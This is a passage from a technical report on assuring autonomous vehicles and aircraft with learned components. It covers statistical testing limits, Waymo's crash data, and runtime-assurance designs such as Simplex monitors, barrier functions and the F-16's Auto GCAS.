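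Somebody still has to show that the detector satisfies the contract, and the usual evidence is statistical. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point to conformal prediction, which gives error bounds without any assumptions about how the network works. Suppose the team measures the detector's position error in 999 scenes, chosen independently from normal service, and the 950th smallest error is 0.4 metres. In the next scene chosen the same way, the error will be at most 0.4 metres with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

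The guarantee is mathematically sound but limited. One failure in 20 is far too many for a safety function, and the guarantee no longer holds if the scenes change, for instance in winter. It is also an average across scenes. If wheelchair users appear in 2 per cent of scenes, the detector could exceed the bound in all of those scenes and still meet the 95 per cent target. The team could calculate a separate bound for wheelchair users if it had enough scenes that included them.

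For a street shuttle, a contract backed by measurements for each group seems the most useful of these approaches. It gives an assessor a specific claim to challenge, in units that matter for safety. A closed-loop proof is better where the surroundings are simple enough to model.

### DARPA's aircraft and underwater vehicle

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme tried several of these ideas on real vehicles. It defined a learned component broadly, and SRI's *DARPA Assured Autonomy* describes it as one that acquires and updates its knowledge through a learning process. The FAA, by contrast, will start with networks that stay fixed once in service.

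For the taxiing trials, Boeing supplied a simulator and a small test aircraft that used a camera and a learned component to follow the centre line. A university team built VerifAI, a toolkit that uses formal models to analyse how a system with learned parts behaves in uncertain surroundings. The researchers added a safety mechanism that checked for abnormal inputs and selected a response. DARPA reported that the aircraft detected an obstacle in the live trial and steered round it. When the researchers obscured the camera's view or added noise, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue.

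Collins Aerospace, working on the same platform with Stanford University and others, simulated a defect in the learned component and showed a monitor intervening to keep the aircraft safe. The team also wrote formal contracts for the system's components, including the learned ones, so that engineers could reason about the whole system from its parts.

The underwater vehicle had the harder job of inspecting structures on the seabed without a map. Teams from Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked on it with Northrop Grumman. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the problem that uses a cheap vehicle called the BlueROV. It follows a pipe or cable using sonar, without satellite positioning and in currents that push it off course. A neural network labels each part of the sonar image. Researchers verified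 properties of these networks and of parts of the closed loop, and recalculated during the mission which positions the vehicle could reach.

DARPA published few figures. It stated that the first phase took 18 months and that the underwater vehicle needed significantly less time and energy for its test mission, but not how much less. It did not report the number of taxi runs, missed obstacles or false alarms, or compare the results with the programme's target for reducing physical trials. The trials showed that the methods can work together on a moving vehicle, but they did not establish how often those methods fail. DARPA said that the technology needed more work before anyone could deploy it.

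### Large pretrained models as components

All of this assumes that a team trained the network for one job, on data the team chose. Developers increasingly rely instead on foundation models, which another company has trained on very large, general collections of text, images or video. Such a model might describe a whole street scene for the shuttle, or even propose what the shuttle should do next.

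Using a component trained on another company's data undermines the verification process at several points. The shuttle's team cannot set requirements for data collected years ago, and may not be able to find out what the data contained. The data may have included the images used for verification, in which case a good test score is weak evidence that the component can handle new images. When the supplier releases a new version, much of the evidence about the old one no longer applies.

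Zheng and colleagues consider formal verification impractical to apply directly to large foundation models, because of the models' size and because nobody can specify what an open-ended model should do. The competition results support this view. The competition's image-classification benchmark for transformers, the type of network behind most foundation models, used versions with fewer than 80,000 parameters, whereas large foundation models have billions.

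They therefore recommend building the assurance around the model. The model would turn camera images into an explicit description of the scene, listing objects with their positions and speeds, but would not control the vehicle. Ordinary software would check the description and plan from it. Each entry would include its units, the time for which it is valid and a measure of uncertainty, and the model would have to be able to report "unknown". Contracts and statistical bounds could then apply to the description, and a simpler verified controller would be ready to take over.

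For the shuttle, the model might report an adult between two parked cars, 9 metres ahead, with an uncertainty of half a metre. Software could reject a report that placed the adult inside a van, or one in which someone moved 20 metres between frames, but not a consistent description that left out a child. Zheng and colleagues accept that perception errors carry through into the description, and their paper is a research agenda that includes no trial of the arrangement.

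The proposal also depends on developers keeping the stages separate. A model that turns camera images directly into steering commands produces no intermediate description to check. It may well drive better, because it can use details that a list of objects leaves out, but its assessors would have to rely almost entirely on tests of the whole vehicle and any independent safeguards it has.

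## How much testing supports a claim of safety

Assessors who cannot inspect how the software decides must instead test the whole vehicle. The distance the vehicle must drive without hurting anyone depends on the failure rate the team wants to claim and how sure it wants to be of that rate.

### The length of a clean run

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). If r is the highest rate the team can tolerate, a system that bad or worse would survive the test with a probability of at most e^(−rn). To claim a rate below r with confidence C, the team makes that probability equal to 1 − C and solves for n:

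n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3, so the clean run must be about three times as long as the average gap between failures at the tolerable rate. An unsafe system would fail this test at least 95 times in 100, but this does not mean that a system that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being safe.

The University of York uses an example rate of one collision per 3.85 million km. A vehicle would need to drive about 11.5 million km without a collision to show that it does at least as well (York prints 11.6 million). Showing that the illustrative shuttle meets its target of one harmful event in 10 million hours would take about 30 million hours without such an event, or 68 years for 100 shuttles running 12 hours a day. Showing that an aircraft meets civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take a single aircraft about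 340,000 years of continuous flight.

The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the test conditions match those in service, that the system does not change and that someone notices every failure. The vague "light rain" domain described earlier violates the second assumption. Its 20,000 km without a collision would support a claim of at most one collision in about 6,700 km. The 200 km in heavier rain would support a claim of only one in 67 km, which is too weak to be useful.

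A single failure lengthens the test considerably. The team now needs the probability of at most one failure, e^(−rn)(1 + rn), to fall to 5 per cent, which happens at n = 4.7/r.

| Failures during the test | Length needed at 95% confidence | York's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/r | 11.5 million km |
| 1 | 4.7/r | 18.3 million km |
| 2 | 6.3/r | 24.2 million km |
| 5 | 10.5/r | 40.5 million km |
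| 10 | 17.0/r | 65.3 million km |

These lengths hold only if nobody changes the software after a failure. Engineers would fix the fault, and the kilometres already driven would then be evidence about a different system. They might restart the count after each fix and stop at the first clean run, but that makes the test too easy to pass. Even if the fixes achieve nothing and the vehicle is exactly at York's limit, it will eventually complete 11.5 million clean kilometres, after driving an average of 73 million in all.

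Systems that are safer than required can also fail the test. One that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure, and even one that is ten times better than required will not pass about a quarter of the time. A developer therefore needs either a large safety margin or a longer test that allows for some failures.

### The limits found in 1993 and 2016

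In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* against relying on testing to establish very low failure rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Ten copies running in parallel would take about 114,000 years to produce a single failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

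They also examined reliability growth models, which use the trend in past failures to predict how reliable a program will be after the next repair. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but just finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. The fastest of the six programs they analysed would have needed 45,000 years.

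Their one exception is a system that rarely receives inputs and that testers can run quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes about 16 months. This exception might cover a shutdown system that acts only occasionally, but not the shuttle, which has to process many images a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit in the same year, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". They are modest because a long run without failure supports only a limited prediction. If every failure rate seems equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for T hours without failing has a T/(T + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing.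 After a year without failure, the chance of a second such year is only 50 per cent. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, even though it recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

In the best-known version for cars, *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated test distances from American crash rates for 2013. The times in brackets are for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph.

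| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, given no failures | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
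| The cars beat human drivers, if they are truly 20% better | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The last row also requires an 80 per cent chance that the test detects the improvement. The distance needed rises sharply as the improvement gets smaller, reaching 215 billion miles for cars with a death rate only 5 per cent lower. The human benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

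Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. That is still true for deaths, but their figures also show that a large fleet could drive enough miles to test claims about injuries and ordinary crashes. People who quote the 11 billion miles often leave this out.

### What can shorten the test

A team can test for less time if it is willing to rely on something it already believes. With conservative Bayesian inference, it counts evidence from before the road test, such as proofs, reviews and component tests. Suppose this evidence makes the team 90 per cent sure (θ = 0.9) that the shuttle's failure rate is practically zero. For the other 10 per cent, the method assumes the worst case, a rate just above the tolerable r, because a clean run is least likely to expose a system that is only slightly too dangerous. After n clean hours, the probability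 that the shuttle meets its target is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−rn))

At θ = 0.9, this reaches 95 per cent when n is about 0.75/r, a quarter of the usual length, so the shuttle fleet would need 17 years instead of 68. But the saving depends almost entirely on θ. The team needs 2.9/r at θ = 0.5, which is nearly the full test, and 5.1/r at θ = 0.1, which is longer than the standard test. A team might justify a θ of 0.9 for the train's controller by tracing and proof. It is hard to see what would justify that value for a learned pedestrian detector that misses a few per cent of people in testing.

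Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, consider only whether a system with a clean record will get through the next stage of service, a more useful question for an operator deciding whether to add vehicles. With θ = 0.9 and the worst possible rate for the remaining 0.1, the chance that the next stage is also clean is at least 97 per cent if that stage is as long as the record so far, and at least 99.6 per cent if it is a tenth as long. An operator could therefore start with a few shuttles and expand in steps. But the result again depends on θ, and on each new stage resembling the previous ones.

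Simulation replaces hours on the road with hours of computing. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a traffic simulator that put the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, through about 6,000 test episodes in 936 hours. The module crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate the researchers used for an average human driver. They gave the module perfect knowledge of the objects and traffic lights around it, so the result excludes perception errors like those in Tempe. A crash rate that high is also easy to measure, whereas supporting the shuttle's target would require a simulator to reproduce very rare events at the right frequency. If simulated pedestrians step out half as often as real ones, the estimated risk from step-outs will be half what it should be, and more runs will reduce the random error in the estimate but not this bias.

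Most simulated trips are uneventful, so testers can use rare-event sampling to concentrate on the dangerous ones. Suppose someone steps out close in front of the shuttle on one trip in 10,000, and the shuttle hits one in 1,000 of those people (both figures are illustrative). The shuttle would then have one collision in 10 million trips. To support the claim, testers would need to simulate 30 million ordinary trips without a collision, or about 3,000 if they simulated only trips where someone steps out.

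In the general form, called importance sampling, testers draw scenes from a distribution q that favours danger and weight each result by p/q, where p is how likely the scene is in real traffic. They need to know p, so someone must have counted the step-outs on the street. They also need to include every dangerous kind of scene, because one they never sample adds nothing to the estimate, and they could easily have left out a woman pushing a bicycle across a main road.

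Extreme value theory uses near misses to estimate how often collisions will happen. Suppose the shuttle passes within a metre of another road user once in 100 hours, and in one of every 100 such cases the gap shrinks to half a metre or less. Statisticians commonly model the share of cases that go at least x metres beyond the threshold as

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. Contact corresponds to x = 1. If ξ is close to 0, these figures predict one contact in a million hours. If ξ is 0.2, they predict one in about 105,000 hours, and if it is −0.2, contact never happens at all. All three curves fit the two observations perfectly. To tell them apart, the team would need a lot of very close calls, and a good shuttle produces few.

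The method also assumes that collisions are just worse versions of near misses. A shuttle that keeps a careful distance from everyone it detects may still hit someone it does not detect, without a series of near misses beforehand.

BMW has claimed that redundant design can reduce the testing needed a hundredfold. For the shuttle, that would mean testing one channel, such as the camera system, for 300,000 hours to show that it fails no more than once in 100,000 hours. To reduce the rate to one failure in 10 million hours, a second channel must catch 99 of every 100 failures of the first.

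Showing this takes about 300 failures, all of them caught, as it did for the attendant. At one failure per 100,000 hours, 300 failures take 30 million hours to occur, which is the long wait the team was trying to avoid. The design may well be much safer. The team can gather failures faster by staging them, but it then has to assume that staged failures resemble real ones.

Butler and Finelli gave a general form of this argument. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more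 often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour layers of diverse protection because they consider testing alone insufficient for very high confidence and doubt that anyone can understand a learned component well enough to provide the rest. They acknowledge that the protective layers in a vehicle often need machine learning too, to detect other road users. A camera and a laser scanner are less likely to miss the same object than two cameras, but the detectors that process their data may still make the same errors if they were trained on the same streets.

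### What Waymo's fleet has shown

Waymo has the largest published record of driving with nobody at the wheel, reporting 271.3 million miles (437 million km) up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives the crash counts implied by Waymo's published reductions. The intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exactly known.

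| Worst outcome for anyone involved | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96 per cent, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48 per cent. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, against an expected 93, and nine injured cyclists, against an expected 65. In these cities, at least, Waymo's safety gains have not come at the expense of people outside the car, a risk Cycling UK feared from self-driving vehicles.

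The human crash rate used for comparison matters as much as the autonomous vehicles' crash count. Waymo's researchers took police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven from the counties where the cars operate, and kept only passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas have more crashes. They also counted crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with a count of human crashes would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

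Police never hear about many minor injuries, so the researchers assumed that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raised the benchmark to match. That estimate is national and may not suit every city, but without the correction the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent. The researchers made no such correction for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything biases those comparisons against Waymo.

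The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, and none of the cities has much snow. It also covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Britain's draft standard instead uses careful and competent drivers for comparison, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. If they had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's reduction would still be about 64 per cent, down from 82.

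Peer-reviewed studies found effects of similar size over fewer miles. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's researchers reported 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) reported 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at junctions over 56.7 million miles, with a 95 per cent interval of 87 to 99 per cent.

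Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent. The insurer Swiss Re led the study, but Waymo collaborated on it.

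Evidence from outside Waymo is more limited. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between human drivers and all American operators that file crash reports. Its results are consistent with Waymo's, because the types of crash that Waymo avoids best make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But the mix of crash types can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

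The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) notes that other operators release little or no mileage data and that no national rule requires them to. Waymo's results therefore cannot substitute for its competitors' results, and a company with a poor record would have less reason to publish. IIHS also mentions a federal investigation into a Waymo car that struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. A low average crash rate does not rule out a specific, fixable fault in how the cars behave near schools.

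It is close to settled that Waymo's cars have far fewer common injury crashes than the average driver on the same streets, and no plausible error in the benchmark would reverse that. The evidence that they have fewer serious-injury crashes is also strong, but three such crashes are too few to establish the exact size of the benefit.

### Deaths

Waymo gives no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would have led to about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed for 95 per cent confidence, and a single death would raise the requirement to 435 million. These figures are rough because the national rate includes freeways and motorcycles.

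Waymo may need far fewer than 11 billion miles to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying it drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 11 billion miles would take 53 years, but that distance assumes cars only 20 per cent safer than human drivers. If Waymo's true death rate is 80 per cent lower than that of human drivers, about 580 million miles would give it a good chance of showing an improvement, and it could reach that total around the end of 2027.

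Until then, the evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Their software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but human drivers had caused every crash in the sample, so it could not include a crash that only software would cause, such as the one in Tempe.

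Some people think the existing record is enough to act on. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security researcher Schneier, quotes a neurosurgeon who compares it to a medical trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is working so well. Schneier thought the neurosurgeon's article sounded as if Waymo had paid for it. The comparison is reasonable for injuries, where the effect is large and there are many cases. It is weaker for deaths, and driving software changes as the record accumulates, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial.

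### Updates and new cities

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many versions of its software and hardware. Waymo defends this by arguing that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and that researchers group several manufacturers' products when they study features such as emergency braking. Combining versions is fair for judging the technology's overall effect, but the older miles are relevant to a passenger using this week's software only if the new version is at least as safe as earlier ones.

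Human drivers on the streets where Waymo operates have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so Waymo would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that a new software version does better. If the whole fleet switched to the new version at once, that would take less than four weeks. The same test for deaths would take about 16 months, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then. The company uses a separate safety case to approve new versions, rather than relying on its crash record.

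Evidence about the old version still supports the new one, but less strongly. If a team is 95 per cent sure that the old version met its safety target and sees a 10 per cent chance that the update has made the system too dangerous, it should be only about 86 per cent sure that the new version meets the target. The 10 per cent figure is hard to justify, especially when engineers have retrained a network and cannot tell which of its behaviours have changed.

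Moving to a new city changes the driving conditions but not the system. Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons because it had driven too few miles there. By June 2026 it listed a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes for Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over the same distance, and an equally safe fleet would have had none about 15 per cent of the time. In Los Angeles, where Waymo also had none, human drivers would have had about ten, so luck is a very unlikely explanation.

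Some evidence suggests that Waymo's performance carries over between cities. Its rate of injury crashes ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles across the five areas, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. But all five areas have mild winters and American road rules, and Waymo had prepared its cars for each of them.

The hospital shuttle would provide much less evidence. The minibuses it replaces cause an expected 0.02 deaths a year, so the shuttle would have to run for 150 years without a death to show that it is no worse. Its operator could learn something useful from minor collisions and near misses within a few years, but only after the shuttle had started carrying passengers.

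## Checking the system while it operates

In runtime assurance, engineers can put a simpler device between the shuttle's main controller and the brakes to check every command and replace the dangerous ones. This is useful because testing before launch cannot show that the controller is safe enough, and engineers cannot trace what its learned parts will do. With the device in place, the team has less to prove about the controller, but it must show that the device works and that the shuttle always has something safe to do instead of following a dangerous command.

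### From a command to the brakes

The standard arrangement is the Simplex architecture. On the shuttle, it might repeat these steps ten times a second:

1. The main controller, which contains the learned components, proposes a steering angle and an acceleration.
2. A monitor predicts where that command would put the shuttle a tenth of a second later.
3. The monitor calculates whether a backup controller could still stop the shuttle safely from there.
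4. If it could, a switch passes on the main controller's command. Otherwise the switch passes on the backup's command, which is to brake in lane.
5. The switch returns control to the main controller when a stated condition holds, such as a clear road ahead.

The backup has only one job, so engineers can verify it in the usual way. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) that the check does not depend on how the main controller works, so a team can install a more complex controller without verifying the monitor again. They still want some confidence in the controller, because runtime assurance supplements that confidence rather than replacing it.

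Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 8 metres a second (29 km/h) towards a stopped van. Its brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it at 3 metres per second squared, a cautious assumption that allows for worn pads and a greasy road. (All the shuttle's figures here are illustrative.) It travels 4 metres before the brakes respond and 8²/(2 × 3) = 10.7 metres while braking, so the monitor must act at least about 14.7 metres from the van. Since the shuttle moves 0.8 metres between checks, the monitor must intervene at the first check that finds the van within about 15.5 metres.

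A shuttle travelling at 8 metres per second, 10 metres from the stopped van, has not yet hit it but can no longer stop in time. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a safety rule now from the smaller set of states in which the system can go on satisfying it. The monitor has to keep the system within the smaller set. For the stopped van, a formula gives the boundary of that set. On a bend with moving traffic there may be no formula, and the monitor has to simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every check. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

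Simulation also allows the use of a backup that nobody has verified. The backup generates an escape plan, and the monitor checks it. If the next plan fails the check, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed. This works only if that plan ends somewhere the vehicle can stay.

The switch also needs a rule for when to return control to the main controller. If it does so the moment the danger clears, a faulty main controller may accelerate towards the van again, making the shuttle brake and lurch forward repeatedly. A "latched" design avoids this by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met, for example until the shuttle has stopped and a remote supervisor has looked at the scene. However, this design also leaves the shuttle standing in the road for longer.

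### Braking by degrees

Switching straight to full braking is abrupt. A gentler method uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A filter picks the command closest to the main controller's that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a constant. Far from the edge, h is large and almost any command will do. At the edge, h is zero and must not fall any further.

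For the shuttle, leaving out the half-second delay, h is the distance to the van minus the braking distance, or d − v²/6. With γ = 1 per second, the condition works out as a limit on acceleration of 3(h/v − 1). At 8 metres a second, the limits are:

| Distance to the van | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 18.7 m | 8 m | 0 (no speeding up) |
| 14.7 m | 4 m | −1.5 m/s² (moderate braking) |
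| 10.7 m | 0 m | −3 m/s² (full braking) |

If the main controller is already braking hard enough, the filter changes nothing. The method takes more computing than a switch and needs an accurate model of how the vehicle responds to commands. When several limits apply at once, there may be no command that satisfies them all.

ASTM F3269, first issued in 2017, was the first standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft. It built on the Simplex design, and a later version also allows filters of this kind. The standard allows several backups, such as one to avoid the ground, another to avoid other aircraft and a third to keep out of forbidden airspace. These can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it might enter forbidden airspace to avoid hitting a hill. An integrated design could look for a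 manoeuvre that avoids both the hill and the airspace, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

### The F-16 that pulls up

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another jet radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, with the student still unconscious, the aircraft rolled level and pulled out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

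The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an example of runtime assurance in which the main controller is a person. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover at that moment, and compares this path with the terrain. If the path is about to come within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft will clear the ground.

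Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. It must tell the pilot when it starts and stops, and the pilot can interrupt it or turn it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this ranking was critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

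In 1995, researchers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, to find out when an intervention by the system would be needless. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. If the system acts with less than 1.5 seconds left before a recovery would scrape the ground, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the intervention is not needless.

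MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also took control of an aircraft automatically, but without most of these safeguards. Auto GCAS intervenes at least as forcefully. The two systems differ mostly in their requirements for failed sensors, warnings and off switches.

Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the collision-avoidance system, Auto GCAS, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. The US Air Force reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in testing that ended in 2010. By the calculation used for road tests, that result supports a failure rate below about one in 560, provided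 that the tests resembled real emergencies.

The count of aircraft saved is unusually good evidence for a safety device, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have crashed without it. The count does not show how many crashes the system failed to prevent. A similar system on a shuttle would not necessarily do as well. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, as AFRL notes, and terrain does not move. An aircraft near the ground can also usually escape by climbing. The shuttle's monitor has to detect vans and children itself, and it may need much the same sensors as the controller it is checking.

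### When the monitor fails too

Suppose the shuttle's main controller makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one error in 10,000. If the two fail independently, an unsafe event happens once every 10 million hours (1,000 × 10,000), which meets the shuttle's target.

Now suppose that 1 per cent of the controller's errors have a cause that also blinds the monitor. Low sun might dazzle a camera that both of them use, or both might rely on the same wrong position on the map. The rate of unsafe events becomes

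1/1,000 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001)

or about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times worse than the target. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other errors would barely help, since nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared 1 per cent.

So the team should focus on finding what the monitor and the system it checks have in common. Analysts can list the sensors, power supplies, clocks, maps and training data that each depends on, and separate as many as they can. Giving the monitor its own laser scanner would help against low sun, though a passing lorry could splash mud over both the scanner and the camera. Tests are a poor substitute for this analysis because, as with redundant channels, it would take about 30 million hours for enough errors to occur naturally to measure the monitor's miss rate.

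The monitor must also detect when its own data is bad. Hobbs and colleagues suggest "heartbeat" signals, which stop when a component fails, and checks that incoming values are plausible. Without these checks, a failed navigation unit could make an aircraft's recovery system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it towards the ground. Monitoring can also expose problems that simulation missed. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for catching space debris, for which engineers wrote 20 requirements. Runtime monitors detected the faults that the engineers injected, and trials on the physical arm revealed limitations that had not appeared in simulation.

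A monitor that intervenes too readily is also dangerous. At ten checks a second, the shuttle's monitor makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raises a false alarm on one check in a million, each shuttle brakes hard for no reason about once every 28 hours. A fleet of 100 running 12 hours a day would have about 43 needless stops a day, compared with 1.2 real errors. If one needless stop in 10,000 led to someone being hurt, perhaps by a car running into the back of the shuttle, these stops would cause harm about once in 280,000 hours. That is 36 times what the shuttle's target allows, without counting the errors the monitor fails to catch.

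Uber's engineers were right to worry in 2018 that false alarms would cause violent braking, but delaying the brakes was a terrible solution. Better solutions include requiring two different sensors to agree, braking gently at first, and waiting until a good driver would already have acted. At 8 metres a second, comfortable braking at 1.5 metres per second squared takes about 25 metres, including the half-second delay, so a sound controller will have started braking well before the monitor's limit of about 15 metres. Each measure reduces protection, and requiring agreement reduces it most, because either sensor can then block a correct alarm.

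The right balance between missed dangers and false alarms depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, which has to avoid false alarms, with lift doors, which should almost never close on a person but may reopen needlessly any number of times. The shuttle falls awkwardly between the two. Zheng and colleagues would use test results to set the threshold at which a monitor intervenes, which is sensible if the tests include enough ordinary traffic to reveal the false alarms.

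### Nowhere safe to stop

All of this assumes that the backup can reach a minimal-risk condition, a stable state in which the system can stay when it cannot continue safely. The guideway train only has to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its backup may circle in an area known to be clear of terrain and traffic, but only until the fuel runs low. Farrell and colleagues report a design for a drone that inspects a mine without satellite positioning. If the drone loses its signal, it retraces its path to the start and lands there. Landing on the spot could damage the drone or, at worst, start a fire or an explosion.

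The shuttle can stop almost anywhere, but some of those places may not be safe to stop in. In Wuhan, China, on the night of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped at about the same time. Spooky (2026), in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*, attributes the number to the city's traffic police and reports that some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside. Some could not open the doors, and others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

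Other drivers can usually get round one car that stops in its lane, but a hundred cars stopping together can block the streets that recovery crews and ambulances need. Whatever the cause in Wuhan, it affected many cars at once, so a risk assessment that treated each stop as a separate event would have badly underestimated the danger. Waymo has had milder versions of the problem. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* mentions a San Francisco blackout that disabled traffic signals and forced the company to take its cars off the road.

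For the shuttle, the team could mark every place on the route where a stop is acceptable and include the next one in the monitor's check. A shuttle 5 metres long takes about three seconds to clear a 20-metre junction at 8 metres a second, so the monitor should let it enter only if the far side is free and the backup could finish the crossing alone. The backup needs its own power and enough sensing to keep driving for those three seconds. That makes it more complex and harder to verify, but a backup that can only brake would sometimes leave passengers in the middle of the junction. The doors should also open from inside without relying on a distant server.

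A series of individually safe commands can still end badly. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that most runtime assurance systems check for immediate dangers, such as a collision or leaving the road, but not whether the vehicle can still finish its trip. Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the 2026 Fourth of July holiday. A car waiting in a queue is in no immediate danger, but a monitor that also compared its remaining charge with the distance to the depot could send it back while it can still get there.

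### Checks that take longer

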